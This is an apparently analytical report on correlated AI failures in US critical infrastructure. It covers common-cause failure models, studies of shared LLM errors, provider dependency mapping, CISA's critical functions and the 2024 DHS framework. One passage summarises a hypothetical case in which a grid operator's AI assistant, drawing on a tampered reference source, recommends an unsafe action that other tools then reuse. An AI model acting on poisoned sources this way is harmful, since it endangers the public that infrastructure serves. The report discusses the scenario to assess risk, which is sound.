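For failures that do have a clear yes or no, reliability engineers have a simple way to allow for shared causes. Karl Fleming devised the beta-factor model in the 1970s for the safety systems of nuclear reactors. Beta (β) is the share of a component's failures that come from a cause which disables the whole group. If each of n components fails with probability p, then:

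`P(all n fail) ≈ βp + [(1 − β)p]ⁿ`

If three sectors each have a 1% chance of losing their AI in a given month, and the failures are independent, all three fail in the same month with probability 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million. If 10% of each sector's failures come from a cause shared by all three, that cause makes them fail together with probability 0.10 × 0.01, or one in a thousand. Three separate faults coinciding adds less than one in a million to this.

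| Share of failures with a shared cause (β) | Chance that all three sectors fail |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1% | about 1 in 10,000 |
| 10% | about 1 in 1,000 |
| 50% | about 1 in 200 |
| 100% | 1 in 100 |

Adding more sectors hardly changes the chance that they all fail. With all 16 sectors and a β of 10%, that chance is still about one in a thousand, whereas it would be one in 10³² if the sectors failed independently.

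The average number of failed sectors is about 0.03 a month in every row. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, October 2026), an analysis of routes to catastrophe, makes the general point that expected losses add up whether or not the failures are independent. An assessment that reports only average losses can therefore completely miss the effect of sharing models. The average does rise if simultaneous failures make each other worse, for example because every sector needs the same repair contractors.

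As a rule of thumb, engineers put β at 1% to 10% for well-designed redundant equipment that they have deliberately separated. Nobody separated the hospital's model from the bank's, and if both use the same hosted service, β for outages could be close to 100%.

Estimating β for AI would require identifying what its users have in common. *Quantitative Evaluation of Common Cause Failures* (2022), a study of software in nuclear control systems, explains that a common-cause failure needs both a cause and a "coupling factor" that lets the cause reach several components. One method it describes scores the features that help prevent shared failures, with weights chosen by reliability engineers. For AI, an analyst could score whether two sectors use different providers and clouds and update on different dates, but the weights would be guesses at first.

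The model's main weakness is its assumption that a shared cause disables either every sector or none. If a provider serves many banks and hospitals but no water utilities, its failure would disable two of the three sectors. The alpha-factor model allows for this by specifying what share of failures disable exactly one component, exactly two, and so on. It needs more data, and *A robust Bayesian approach to modelling epistemic uncertainty in common-cause failure models* (2013) notes that engineers generally know a lot about a component's total failure rate but very little about how often components fail together.

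### How alike different companies' models are

If the hospital and the bank use models from different companies, β for wrong answers depends on whether those models make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using two public collections of multiple-choice results. They looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong, because two good models agree on most questions simply by being right.

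In the first collection, with 71 models and about 14,000 questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Random choice among the three wrong options would give 33%. In the second, with 349 models and about 12,000 questions, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when different companies had built them on different architectures.

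That last result matters most for infrastructure, since operators will tend to choose among the few strongest models. It may be somewhat inflated, because where a benchmark's answer key is mistaken, good models would agree on the right answer and all be marked wrong.

Researchers call the spread of one model across many decision-makers algorithmic monoculture. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed in 2021 that it can lower the overall quality of decisions even when the shared model is more accurate than what each organisation would otherwise use. To test a related concern, Kim and colleagues used real CVs and job descriptions to simulate hiring by up to 20 firms, each of which interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms had ranked applicants at random, each applicant would have had a 0.3% chance of getting no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model,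 about 20% of applicants got none. Some of them were presumably unsuited to the job, and independent human recruiters would have rejected them too, so shared error explains only part of the gap.

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to forecast 568 yes-or-no questions that had already been settled. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. Averaging three forecasts with that correlation removes only about 15% of the variance in their errors, compared with 67% if the errors were independent. However, the correlation exaggerates how similar the models are, because their errors are measured from the same outcomes. Even two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have a correlation of 1.

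Spiro also checked whether human forecasters had picked up the models' biases, using 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch, and found no significant effect. With so few questions, the test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it estimated, so the result is weak evidence that people can still serve as an independent check.

### Whether a second provider helps

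An operator that buys models from several companies and takes a majority vote can get worse answers than it would from the best model alone. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of legal questions, while the best model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the models that were wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time, so they often outvoted the ones that were right.

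Results in programming are more favourable. Engineers have long tried to make software safer by having separate teams write the same program and using the output that most versions agree on. Knight and Leveson showed in a 1980s experiment that such versions often fail on the same inputs. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested the same idea with 12 language models and 224 problems. If one program fails 6 of 30 tests and another fails 5, chance alone predicts one failure in common. About two-thirds of the pairs shared significantly more failures than chance predicted.

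Voting still raised average reliability slightly, from 0.88 to 0.90 with three programs and 0.91 with five. That was 43% to 44% of the gain that independent failures would have allowed, and the share fell to about a quarter when all the programs came from one model. Failures overlapped more on extreme inputs than on ordinary ones. Emergencies produce unusual inputs, so a backup model that looked independent in routine use could prove less independent when an operator needed it.

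*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) reports a larger gain from another experiment, in which a vote among three versions cut average failures from about 387 to 131. It also warns that operators must measure independence again whenever a provider updates a model. Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models had more distinctive failures, but Kim and colleagues found the opposite for multiple-choice questions, so it isn't clear whether models will become more alike as they improve.

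Adding more models has limited value. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) proves that if every pair of models is equally correlated, the group's error rate can stay above zero no matter how many models are added. Models that give different answers can also share weaknesses. *Divergent Recommendations, Convergent Diagnoses* (2026) compared product recommendations from OpenAI and Anthropic systems. The two often named different brands, but the study reports 95.1% convergence in how they failed, mostly because neither had found a brand at all.

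A backup that is not a language model may do better than one that is. Almeida, Gashi and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement*, paired programs so that a pair failed only if both members did. On one task, where a single program failed about once in 100,000 tests, pairing two programs written by language models cut the failure rate 119-fold. Two human-written programs cut it 212-fold, and a mixed pair cut it 407-fold. If the two programs had failed independently, pairing them would have cut it about 100,000-fold. Mixed pairs did best in almost all comparisons. In a few, they failed together less often than independent programs would, because each tended to work where the other failed.

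These ratios assume that the system can tell which program is right. When a doctor and a model disagree about a scan, for example, someone has to decide which is right. Even so, the results favour keeping older software or trained staff as the fallback for an AI tool, rather than adding a second AI tool.

All this research concerns models that give the same wrong answer to the same question, and does not examine whether two services stop at the same moment. A bank that uses models from two companies could be well protected against an outage but still vulnerable to a shared mistake, so an analyst needs a separate β for each kind of failure.

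### What the CSIRO review infers

There is much less evidence from infrastructure itself. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, August 2026) is a review for CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, of 226 sources on AI and infrastructure security. It sorts the risks into five groups: new abilities for attackers and defenders, compromise of AI before an operator starts using it, spread between systems, loss of human control, and operators' limited capacity to respond.

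They call the spread between systems "cross-system propagation" and describe four forms of it:

- AI software adds new links between sectors, along which ordinary cascades can travel.
- Automated systems react to each other faster than people can step in.
- One problem in a shared model reaches many operators at once.
- AI systems meant to protect equipment respond to a disturbance in ways that make it worse.

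Only 23 of the 226 sources deal with any of this, compared with 157 on new abilities. Thapa and colleagues call the evidence sparse and say AI "plausibly" introduces new links. They warn that their counts show how much people have written about a risk, not how often it has happened. For shared models, they cite a threat model and a review of risk management for AI agents, both of which are arguments about what could go wrong.

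The main illustration is also hypothetical. A grid operator's AI assistant draws on a reference source that someone has tampered with and recommends an unsafe but plausible action. A tired operator accepts it because it looks like normal procedure. Other tools then reuse the bad information, which spreads the error and delays its discovery. The scenario is believable, and a measure of inoperability would not show the problem until equipment began to fail.

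The closest observed case to the fourth form is the pair of disturbances in Virginia, where protective equipment disconnected data centres from the grid and strained it. But that equipment was ordinary electrical controls and did not involve an AI model. For now, the review is more useful as a list of things to look for than as evidence of how common they are.

The review classifies shared models under propagation, which also blurs the distinction between common-cause failures and cascades. That distinction matters for the calculation. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that both can happen in the same event, but that "correlation alone does not demonstrate a cascade".

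An analyst can often tell a common-cause failure from a cascade by asking whether repairing one sector would help another. If a hospital stopped because its bank could not process payments, repairing the bank would help the hospital, but it would not help if a model update had disabled both institutions' tools in the same minute. Stocks and standby equipment slow a cascade, whereas a common-cause failure calls for backups that the same cause would not disable.

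Confusing failures from a shared cause with dependence between sectors would also distort the model's coefficients. Suppose an analyst estimates dependence from past outages and finds that banks and hospitals usually fail together. If they do so because they share a provider, the model will show a link between banking and health that does not exist, and will imply that protecting banks would protect hospitals.

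### Provider nodes and shared layers

The simplest way to represent sharing in the model is to replace the single AI sector with one node for each provider, linked to every sector that uses it. The next table applies this to the invented example in the previous section, in which a complete AI failure directly reduces output by 10% in energy, 5% in communications and 20% in finance. Provider A and Provider B each supply half of all AI services. The figures are first-round losses, which exclude knock-on effects.

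| Sector | One AI node, half of it fails | Provider A fails | Provider B fails | A cloud that both rent fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 5% | 0% | 10% | 10% |
| Communications | 2.5% | 5% | 0% | 5% |
| Finance | 10% | 15% | 5% | 20% |

The single node averages two quite different events. Provider A's failure barely affects the grid, while Provider B's harms the energy sector twice as much as the average. The last column shows why the model needs links between providers and the clouds they rent from. Without those links, it would treat a joint failure of A and B as a rare coincidence.

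Provider nodes are enough to represent outages and policy changes, but not flaws in the models themselves. A utility that runs a downloaded model on its own computers doesn't depend on the developer's servers, but any flaw in the model still affects it. The analyst can represent this by adding a layer of nodes beneath all the sectors, with separate nodes for clouds, hosted services and model versions. A hospital that uses a hosted service depends on all three types, while the utility depends only on the model version.

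A layered model can also give each node more than two states, as Clavijo Mesa and colleagues did for power and water. A node for an AI model version might need only three: working, stopped, and running with an unusual number of errors. The third state would reduce the quality of a sector's work but not the quantity, an effect that a single inoperability figure cannot represent.

To draw the links, the analyst would need to know from each operator:

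- which model and version it uses, for which tasks
- which company hosts the model, and in which cloud region
- whether updates install themselves or wait for approval
- how much of its output relies on the model, and who checks the answers
- what it would use instead.

Few operators could supply all this today. Thapa and colleagues recommend AI bills of materials, which are inventories of the models, data and services inside a product, but they describe the tools for making them as immature. Suppliers often withhold the details, and staff use chatbots that their employers have not approved and would not list. An inventory also shows only where a model came from, not whether its answers are right.

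Model providers could fill some of the gaps, since each knows its direct customers. But a provider's list would not include a hospital that buys a note-taking product built on the provider's model from a software company, so someone would also have to trace the chain through the software company.

### Why the effect may be weaker

Sectors use models for different tasks. A hospital might use a model to summarise consultations and a bank might use the same model to write code, so a flaw in how it reads drug doses would not affect the bank. Benchmarks test every model on the same questions, so they probably overstate how often users in different sectors would encounter the same mistake on the same day. The flaws most likely to cause failures across sectors are in abilities that every sector needs, such as reading dates or following instructions.

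Models with downloadable weights help most against problems at the provider. A local copy keeps working during a provider outage, and the developer's faulty updates and policy changes do not alter files already on the operator's disk, although a new licence could restrict later versions. Operators who install updates at different times also protect each other, because the first to install a bad one can warn the rest. However, corrections also spread more slowly, because a provider can fix a hosted model for all its customers in an hour, while a flaw in a downloaded model remains until every operator has replaced its copy.

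Further training on an operator's own data may change some of a model's errors, but the errors of different copies are unlikely to become independent. In Kim and colleagues' larger collection of models, sharing an architecture raised agreement on wrong answers by about eight percentage points, and sharing a developer raised it by about seven. These increases are modest beside the average agreement of 42%, most of which did not depend on who had built the models. Switching to a different developer's model should therefore protect a utility well from the old developer's outages, but much less from the mistakes its model made.

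## Mapping dependence by function instead of by sector

Provider nodes show which companies supply a sector with AI, but not which of the sector's activities would stop without it. Energy companies schedule power stations, repair lines and send out bills, and losing an AI tool would matter far more for some of these tasks than for others. The main alternative to adding AI as a seventeenth sector is to list what society must keep doing and record where each activity uses AI. The US government already has a list to start from.

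### The 55 national critical functions

In April 2019, CISA published a list of national critical functions that it had worked on with all 16 sectors. CISA (2019) presented the list as a move away from looking at risk one sector at a time. The functions are activities of government and business so vital that their "disruption, corruption, or dysfunction" would have a debilitating effect on the country. Most of this definition comes from the 2001 Act, but the Act covers only the "incapacity or destruction" of systems and assets. The newer wording suits AI better because a model that keeps running but gives wrong answers is dysfunctional without being incapacitated.

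CISA's fact sheet *National Critical Functions* sorts the functions into four groups. Most of the examples here come from the full list, CISA's *National Critical Functions Set*.

| Group | Number of functions | What it covers | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connect | 9 | Sending and receiving data | Internet routing; satellite access; positioning, navigation and timing |
| Distribute | 9 | Moving goods, people and utilities | Transmitting electricity; carrying cargo and passengers by rail |
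| Manage | 24 | Processes that protect national security and public health and safety | Conducting elections; managing hazardous materials |
| Supply | 13 | Materials, goods and services for the economy | Supplying water; providing housing |

CISA's list of 55 critical functions includes satellite positioning and timing, which have no sector of their own. CISA could in principle add AI to the list without creating a sector for it. AI is not currently on the list, although selling it would fall under the function of providing information technology products and services. Where AI is involved in the other functions, it is mostly one way of carrying them out.

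### Breaking a function down

Analysts divide a function into smaller parts to find out what it relies on. In the US Government Accountability Office's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2022), for example, supplying water depends on public water systems, which depend on assets such as treatment plants.

By December 2021, CISA had divided the 55 functions into 294 main sub-functions, and these into 1,059 smaller ones, according to *Status Update on the National Critical Functions* (Kolasky, 2021). It had divided some functions further, for a total of 3,319 sub-functions. The results were uneven because several teams had worked with little guidance. Some listed activities, while others listed kinds of facility.

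Secora, Koolman and colleagues (2024), in *Implementation of a Holistic Risk Framework for Critical Infrastructure*, describe how CISA and several national laboratories then redid the work with four fixed levels. Their example is farming:

1. The function is to produce and provide agricultural products and services.
2. One action it requires is agricultural production.
3. One part of that action is operating production. The other possible parts are maintaining, supporting and connecting it.
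4. One operation within that part is distributing water to crops.

CISA links each operation to the kinds of facility that carry it out, and then to actual facilities and their owners. The facilities come from a dataset of more than two million. The classification of facilities dates from 2011, so an analyst would probably have to add a category for hosted AI. CISA was preparing a new version in 2024.

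Secora and colleagues want the four upper levels to record what has to be done, not how. If a utility replaces a human forecaster with a model, it still has to forecast demand, so those levels stay the same. Analysts therefore don't have to redraw the map whenever technology changes, but AI appears only in the lower levels, among the facilities and suppliers.

In mapping links between functions, CISA's analysts kept only direct, high-impact dependencies that take effect within a week. This rule could exclude AI from the map altogether. Most infrastructure operators could probably maintain basic service without hosted AI for more than a week, as the earlier sector estimates suggest. Their dependence on AI would then not qualify, even if a month without it would cause serious trouble. An analyst studying AI should therefore keep the slower links and label each with the time it takes to cause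 harm.

### Transmitting electricity, from top to bottom

Power stations generally produce electricity at 5 to 34.5 kilovolts. According to the Department of Energy's *Electricity Grid Backgrounder* (2023), substations raise the voltage, typically to between 115 and 765 kilovolts, to reduce losses over long distances. Other substations lower the voltage again before the electricity reaches local networks. Grid operators have to keep the flow on each line within safe limits, decide when to take lines out of service for repair, and respond when a line fails.

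The following breakdown is an illustration based on CISA's levels, using a tool that California's grid operator, CAISO, was testing in 2025:

1. *Function:* transmit electricity.
2. *Action:* run the high-voltage network.
3. *Part of the action:* maintain the network.
4. *Operation:* schedule equipment outages for repairs.
5. *Facility and owner:* CAISO's control centre.
6. *Software supplier:* OATI, which makes Genie, the assistant that CAISO was testing on outage reports.
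7. *Model and host:* the model inside Genie and the computers that run it.

CISA's framework reaches the fifth step. An analyst of AI has to add the last two, which determine what would stop the tool.

The next table covers more of the function. The Texas entries come from *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a review by ERCOT, the operator that manages about 90% of the state's electricity demand. Most of the others come from *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector* (Stewart, Yockey and colleagues, 2025), a study by Idaho National Laboratory. *AI for Transmission Operations and Planning* (Tuohy, 2025) describes the work on estimating the state of the grid. The fallbacks are estimates.

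| Operation | Where AI enters | Advises or acts? | Provider | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast supply and demand | Forecasts for batteries and large customers, in use in Texas | Advises | ERCOT itself | Simpler forecasts and larger reserves |
| Schedule repairs | Assistant that reads outage reports, on trial in California | Advises | OATI, plus whoever supplies and hosts its model | Engineers read the reports |
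| Estimate the state of the grid | Neural networks that work from a limited number of sensors, in development | Would advise | Not settled | Existing estimation software |
| Keep flows within limits | Fast approximations of power-flow calculations, in development | Could do either | Not settled | Existing software, which is slower |
| Watch lines for fire | Sensors and models, in use in California | Can act, by cutting power to a line | Varies by utility | Patrols, weather warnings and operators' judgement |
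| Respond to emergencies | Language model that recommends actions such as disconnecting customers, an idea at ERCOT | Would advise | Not settled | Written procedures and trained operators |

Only two of the six uses were more than trials or plans. ERCOT's forecasts predict how much charge the state's batteries will hold and how much power large flexible customers will draw. They cover the next two hours in five-minute steps and the next day and week in hourly steps. The main forecast averages seven models, all older kinds of machine learning. ERCOT built the tools itself, so an outage at OpenAI or Anthropic should not affect them.

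The fire-detection systems are the only tools in use here that can act. A false alarm from one of them could cut off customers, so it would interrupt transmission more directly than a failure of the detection system would. If the system failed, power would keep flowing, and the danger would be an unnoticed fire.

Security rules also slow the spread of hosted AI in this function. ERCOT reports that NERC's standards limit its use of cloud services and may need new definitions before critical grid systems can run in the cloud. Smaller utilities face less regulation, and Stewart and colleagues write that many have moved to the cloud quickly. An average for the whole energy sector would combine these two groups.

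### What a sector table leaves out

That average could lead a model to predict a cascade that would not happen. In the earlier invented example, a complete AI failure cuts energy's output by 10%, and communications lose another 4% because they need energy. Suppose the energy loss is all in billing and customer service, while transmission continues. Telephone masts would still have electricity, so the 4% loss would not occur. A map of functions would separate transmission from billing and customer service.

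Mapping by function would also distinguish transmission from local distribution, which CISA counts as a separate function. Stewart and colleagues describe how Entergy Louisiana uses AI on electricity meter data to find transformers close to failing, which has reportedly prevented 536 outages. Losing this system might cause more neighbourhood power cuts, whereas a transmission failure can black out a region.

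A table of dependencies between sectors leaves out those between companies in the same sector. For example, Dairyland Power Cooperative developed a private AI platform called VoltWrite and now offers it to other rural electricity cooperatives. If several of them came to rely on it, one fault at Dairyland could affect them all.

### How the asset lists have fared

Before CISA turned to functions, the government tried listing assets. It first produced the database of 77,069 entries, which included petting zoos, and then the classified list of 1,404. The database's inspectors also complained that nothing guaranteed it contained the assets that mattered. The Congressional Research Service traces the difficulty of identifying such assets back to the Second World War, when Allied planners struggled to find targets whose loss would cripple the Axis economy. The economy adapted even though their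 bombs often hit the target.

In interviews for GAO's 2022 report, nine of 12 CISA officials and all ten interviewees from infrastructure organisations doubted the relevance and usefulness of the classified list. The infrastructure organisations considered cyberattacks one of their most common threats, but the list did not reflect this. No more than 14 of the 56 states and territories had sent updates in any year since fiscal 2017, although the list helps determine federal preparedness grants. Some states said they lacked the expertise to work out what a failure would do.

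CISA has since asked more states for nominations and now lets them base a nomination on a cyber event. A state could try to nominate an AI data centre on that basis, but it would still have to show that the consequences would be severe enough. A state that can't model the failure of a power station probably can't model the failure of a foundation model either.

### How the functions have fared

GAO found that most of the infrastructure organisations it interviewed had not been involved in the functions framework, did not know about it or did not understand its goals. Of 25 owners and operators, only seven knew about the list and supported it, according to SC Media's *DHS, CISA must better coordinate with stakeholders to protect critical infrastructure*. Organisations could not tell where they fitted in or what they should do differently. CISA replied that it had designed the functions for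 national analysis, so local operators were the least likely to know them.

CISA also had no written plan for what the framework was meant to achieve. GAO has accepted CISA's later efforts to involve more organisations, but its recommendation to write down goals and strategies was still open at its last update in June 2024. CISA had said it would start on this alongside a new national plan due in April 2025.

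The framework has nonetheless been useful for studying problems that affect many sectors. CISA used it to analyse the effects of COVID-19. PreventionWeb's *Assessing risk to the national critical functions* describes a study of how eight climate hazards, including floods, wildfires and extreme heat, could affect 27 priority functions.

An AI study could follow the same design, replacing the climate hazards with provider outages, faulty updates, shared flaws, policy changes and plausible but wrong answers. Five types of failure and 27 functions would give the analyst 135 combinations to assess. Tracing a failure from one function to the next would be harder. *Mitigating Risk That Climate Change Poses to the National Critical Functions* (Resetar, Lauland and colleagues, 2024) still recommended building tools for analysing links between functions.

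### Systemically important entities

The April 2024 memorandum on critical infrastructure, known as NSM-22, added a third kind of list, this one of organisations. It directed CISA's director to identify "systemically important entities", which are organisations that own, operate or otherwise control critical infrastructure whose disruption or malfunction could cause "nationally significant and cascading negative impacts" on security, the economy, or public health or safety. The memorandum did not prescribe a method for finding them. According to the Congressional Research Service, it extended a 2013 directive that had called for a yearly list of infrastructure at high risk from cyberattacks.

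The list was meant to help the government decide where to direct its support and which organisations should face risk management requirements. CISA's October 2026 strategy also focuses on the highest-risk infrastructure rather than treating all of a sector's members alike. An advantage of listing organisations is that the government could add a single AI provider without deciding whether AI is a sector.

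Amazon, Microsoft and Google would have a strong case for inclusion because of their cloud businesses alone. Amazon's failures in 2025 and 2026 disrupted services in several sectors.

A company that develops models but rents its computers has a weaker case. The government would first have to accept that the model, or the service built on it, is critical infrastructure that the company controls, and would then need evidence of national harm. Claude's outages in 2026 caused no documented interruption to basic services. The strongest evidence is that the Pentagon took seven months to replace Claude. A sudden loss might have been nationally significant, but to qualify it would also have had to cascade.

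The word "cascading" is a problem for AI in particular. A faulty update that disabled tools in banks, hospitals and utilities at once would be a common-cause failure, not a cascade. Officials who read the definition strictly could therefore leave out a company whose mistakes could do enormous damage. They would probably read it more loosely, since the list is meant to find organisations whose failure would spread widely.

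### Using language models to draw the map

Collecting dependencies by hand is slow, so Nurjahan, Khatun and colleagues at Louisiana State University tested whether language models could extract them from documents. In *An Evidence-First Multi-LLM Framework for Auditable Critical-Infrastructure Dependency Modeling* (September 2026), they reported results for nine projects in natural gas, water and electricity distribution. They used one document for each project, such as a user manual or an upgrade plan. At least two of the documents described invented systems.

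Three small models, with 4 to 12 billion parameters, read the documents separately. Each listed the components it found, such as pumps and controllers, and then the dependencies between them, citing a passage for each. The researchers' software checked whether the passages supported the claims, merged different names for the same component, and matched both ends of each dependency to components on the merged list. The researchers compared the result with a list they had made by reading the documents themselves.

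| | Components | Dependencies |
|---|---|---|
| On the researchers' own list | 284 | 102 |
| Proposed by the three models, including duplicates | 5,269 | 3,215 |
| Share of proposals that the cited passage supported | 99.9% | 46.8% |
| Share of the merged results that more than one model found | 21.5% | 2.7% |
| Share of the researchers' list recovered | 69.37% | 3.92% with the right two components and direction; 0.98% with the right relationship too |

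The models and software recovered 197 of the 284 components, but only four of the 102 dependencies had the right components and direction. Only one of those four also had the right relationship.

Dependencies are harder to identify than components, partly because the system has to get several things right for each one. To record that a pump depends on a controller, it has to find both, recognise them under whatever names the document uses, establish that one needs the other, and get the direction right. Missed components explain only part of the loss. If the system finds 69% of components and its misses are independent, it should still find both components in about 48% of dependencies.

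Most of the remaining loss came from matching names. The software could automatically match both ends of only 403 of the 1,502 supported dependencies. After further checks and merging, 215 different pairs of components were left, and only 20 joined two components on the researchers' list. Two of the 20 were real dependencies in the wrong direction, and 14 were not listed as dependencies at all.

The scoring was strict. "Distribution transformers" did not count as a match for "distribution transformer", and the researchers left out dependencies that the documents did not clearly support. Some of the models' extra findings may therefore have been correct. But all 102 dependencies the researchers found were in the same documents the models read. Today's best models are far larger than the three in the study and might do much better. The researchers chose models they could run on their own machines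 because these documents can contain sensitive details that an operator would not want to send to a provider.

Better models would not solve the problem for AI dependencies, because an engineering manual is unlikely to record which chatbot the maintenance staff use or which company hosts it. Human reviewers make the final decisions in the study, but it has not yet measured how much they improve the map or how long they take. For now, such a system could give an analyst a starting list of components, but not dependencies ready to use in a calculation.

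### Choosing between functions and sectors

A function map is better than a sector map for finding where AI matters. It shows whether the AI advises or acts, and it lets an analyst trace one provider through activities in many sectors. The analyst can also measure losses in units that suit each activity, which avoids the input-output models' weakness of using spending to measure dependence. For electricity distribution, for example, Kolasky suggests a threshold of 100,000 customers without power for more than 48 hours.

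Mapping dependence by function requires a lot of data. If each of CISA's 3,319 sub-functions required one-hour interviews with ten operators, the interviews alone would take more than 33,000 hours, or about a year's work for 17 people. Many operators would not have the answers. ERCOT describes much of its own data as "incomplete, inconsistent, dispersed, and difficult to access". The Midwestern Governors Association's *EEPIC Interdependency Planning* warns that planners may not know which functions in other sectors the grid needs, partly because of data protection.

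The government has collected information like this before, on a small scale. DHS's *Sector Resilience Report* (2014) covers assessments of 41 electrical substations, of which 62% depended on communications and 77% on information technology to keep operating. Assessors could ask about dependence on AI in the same way, but the answers would go out of date much faster than those about a telephone line.

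Sectors are too coarse for this analysis, but they have people whose job is to talk to operators. Each sector has a lead agency with legal duties, while no agency leads a function such as transmitting electricity. But GAO found in 2023 that CISA had no milestones or timelines for completing its efforts to help the lead agencies with those duties. Mapping by function also depends on the sectors, because CISA relied on the lead agencies and industry councils to check how it had broken the functions down. In 2025, DHS abolished the legal framework for confidential meetings, which made information from operators harder to collect for either approach.

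An analyst could therefore organise the map by function but collect the data through the sectors. For example, the Department of Energy could ask grid operators about transmission and the Treasury could ask banks about payments, using the same questions about models, hosts and fallbacks. It would make sense to start with functions where AI already acts without human approval, or where few staff could still take over.

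## The 2024 US framework on AI roles in critical infrastructure

On November 14, 2024, DHS published the *Roles and Responsibilities Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Critical Infrastructure*, a set of voluntary recommendations covering all 16 sectors. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2025) calls it the first AI framework specific to US critical infrastructure. DHS divided responsibility along the AI supply chain, from cloud providers to the operators that use the finished tools, rather than creating a sector for AI.

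### The order behind the framework

The framework grew out of an executive order on AI that President Biden signed on October 30, 2023. According to the text in the Federal Register (2023), the order's plan for critical infrastructure included these steps:

1. Within 90 days, and every year afterwards, the sectors' lead agencies would assess how AI could expose their sectors to critical failures, physical attacks and cyberattacks. They would coordinate with CISA, which would consider risks that cross sectors.
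2. Within 180 days, DHS would build existing advice on AI risk into safety and security guidelines for operators.
3. Within 240 days of finishing the guidelines, the White House would coordinate steps to make all or part of them mandatory.
4. DHS would set up an Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board to advise the department and infrastructure operators.

The plan to make guidance binding applied to the guidelines for operators that DHS published in April 2024, not to the framework that followed in November.

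Nine agencies delivered 17 risk assessments, one for each sector and one for election infrastructure. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) compares them with six steps that a sound assessment should include. All 17 listed uses of AI, and 16 fully covered ways to reduce the risks. But only one addressed how likely the risks were, and none measured the level of risk, which requires both likelihood and severity. Ten did not match protections to particular risks at all.

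The agencies told GAO that 90 days was too short and that they had little data. DHS's template hadn't asked them for likelihoods either.

CISA reviewed the assessments, and DHS used the results in its April guidelines. Jen Easterly, then CISA's director, called the guidelines the agency's first "cross-sector analysis" of AI risks to infrastructure, according to SC Media. The guidelines recommend that operators decide who is responsible for AI (govern), find out where they use it and what could go wrong (map), test and track the risks (measure), and act on the most important ones (manage). These four categories come from an earlier framework by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

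The lead agencies found more than 150 beneficial uses of AI, which the guidelines sort into ten categories, such as forecasting and customer service. The agencies reported that their sectors had mainly adopted AI for work that was already partly automated. This suggests that many operators could still have gone back to older software in early 2024, although the agencies did not measure how well that would have worked.

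### Who sat on the board

DHS named 22 board members in April 2024. This table groups the list published by Federal News Network.

| Group | Members | Organisations or offices |
|---|---|---|
| Technology companies | 10 | OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, AMD, IBM, Cisco, Adobe |
| Other companies | 3 | Delta Air Lines, Occidental Petroleum, Northrop Grumman |
| Civil society and research | 6 | Center for Democracy and Technology, Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, Humane Intelligence, Stanford's AI institute, Brookings Institution |
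| Government | 3 | Governor of Maryland, mayor of Seattle, White House science office |

Thirteen of the 22 members ran companies, mostly suppliers of AI or the technology it needs. No electricity company, bank, hospital or telephone company had a seat, but the city of Seattle did, and it owns its electricity and water utilities.

The job of DHS's AI safety and security board included recommending how to prevent and prepare for "AI-related disruptions to critical services", according to Intelligence Community News' *DHS stands up AI safety and security board*. Biometric Update's *DHS releases framework for the use of AI in critical infrastructure* reports that the board first met in May 2024. Its members concluded that every layer of the AI supply chain needed clear guidance, and DHS developed the framework in response, according to the Homeland Security Digital Library's *Artificial Intelligence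 in Critical Infrastructure*.

### Three categories of risk

The framework uses three risk categories that CISA had drawn up in December 2023:

- *Attacks using AI* are physical attacks or cyberattacks that someone uses AI to plan, improve or carry out on a larger scale.
- *Attacks targeting AI systems* interfere with AI that supports infrastructure, for example by manipulating it into harmful behaviour.
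- *Failures in AI design and implementation* are mistakes in planning, building or running AI that make it malfunction or behave in unintended ways.

Attacks using AI are weak evidence of dependence on it, because a criminal can use AI against a water utility that has none. Attacks on AI systems and design failures matter more for the lifeline question, because they harm organisations that rely on the affected systems. The April DHS guidelines had listed both too much and too little reliance on AI as possible design failures, according to Hogan Lovells' *DHS issues AI security and safety guidelines for critical infrastructure*. The guidelines therefore recognised dependence as a risk but did not measure its extent.

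Some failures that matter for a lifeline are hard to fit into these three categories. If a flood closes a data centre, or a provider stops serving a group of customers, nobody has attacked anything and the model may have no fault. Calling the customer's lack of a substitute a planning failure would shift attention from the supplier to the customer. An assessment that uses the three categories should therefore add ordinary outages and changes in provider policy.

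### A utility buys a forecasting tool

The framework assigns responsibilities to five groups across five areas: securing environments, designing models and systems responsibly, governing data, deploying AI safely, and monitoring its performance and effects.

Suppose an electricity utility buys a tool that predicts the next day's demand. The tool uses a developer's model, which runs on a cloud company's computers. The recommendations in this table come from summaries by Morrison Foerster and Alston & Bird, and from Federal News Network's *DHS unveils ‘practical’ AI responsibilities for critical infrastructure*. The last column applies them to this hypothetical tool.

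| Role | Some recommended duties | Possible meaning for the forecasting tool |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud and compute providers | Check suppliers, test systems, and plan backups with customers that run critical services | Agree with the utility where the model will run if its usual data centre fails |
| AI developers | Test models in normal and unusual conditions, and help customers assess the risks | Test the forecasts on heat waves and holidays, and show the utility the results |
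| Infrastructure operators | Keep people involved in consequential decisions, involve senior executives, and be open about the use of AI | Have staff check each forecast before buying power |
| Civil society | Help developers write practical standards, and inform the public and policymakers | Help define what a supplier should disclose about a forecast's accuracy |
| Public sector | Use laws and regulations to advance standards, and clarify how to report incidents | Tell the utility which forecasting failures to report, and to whom |

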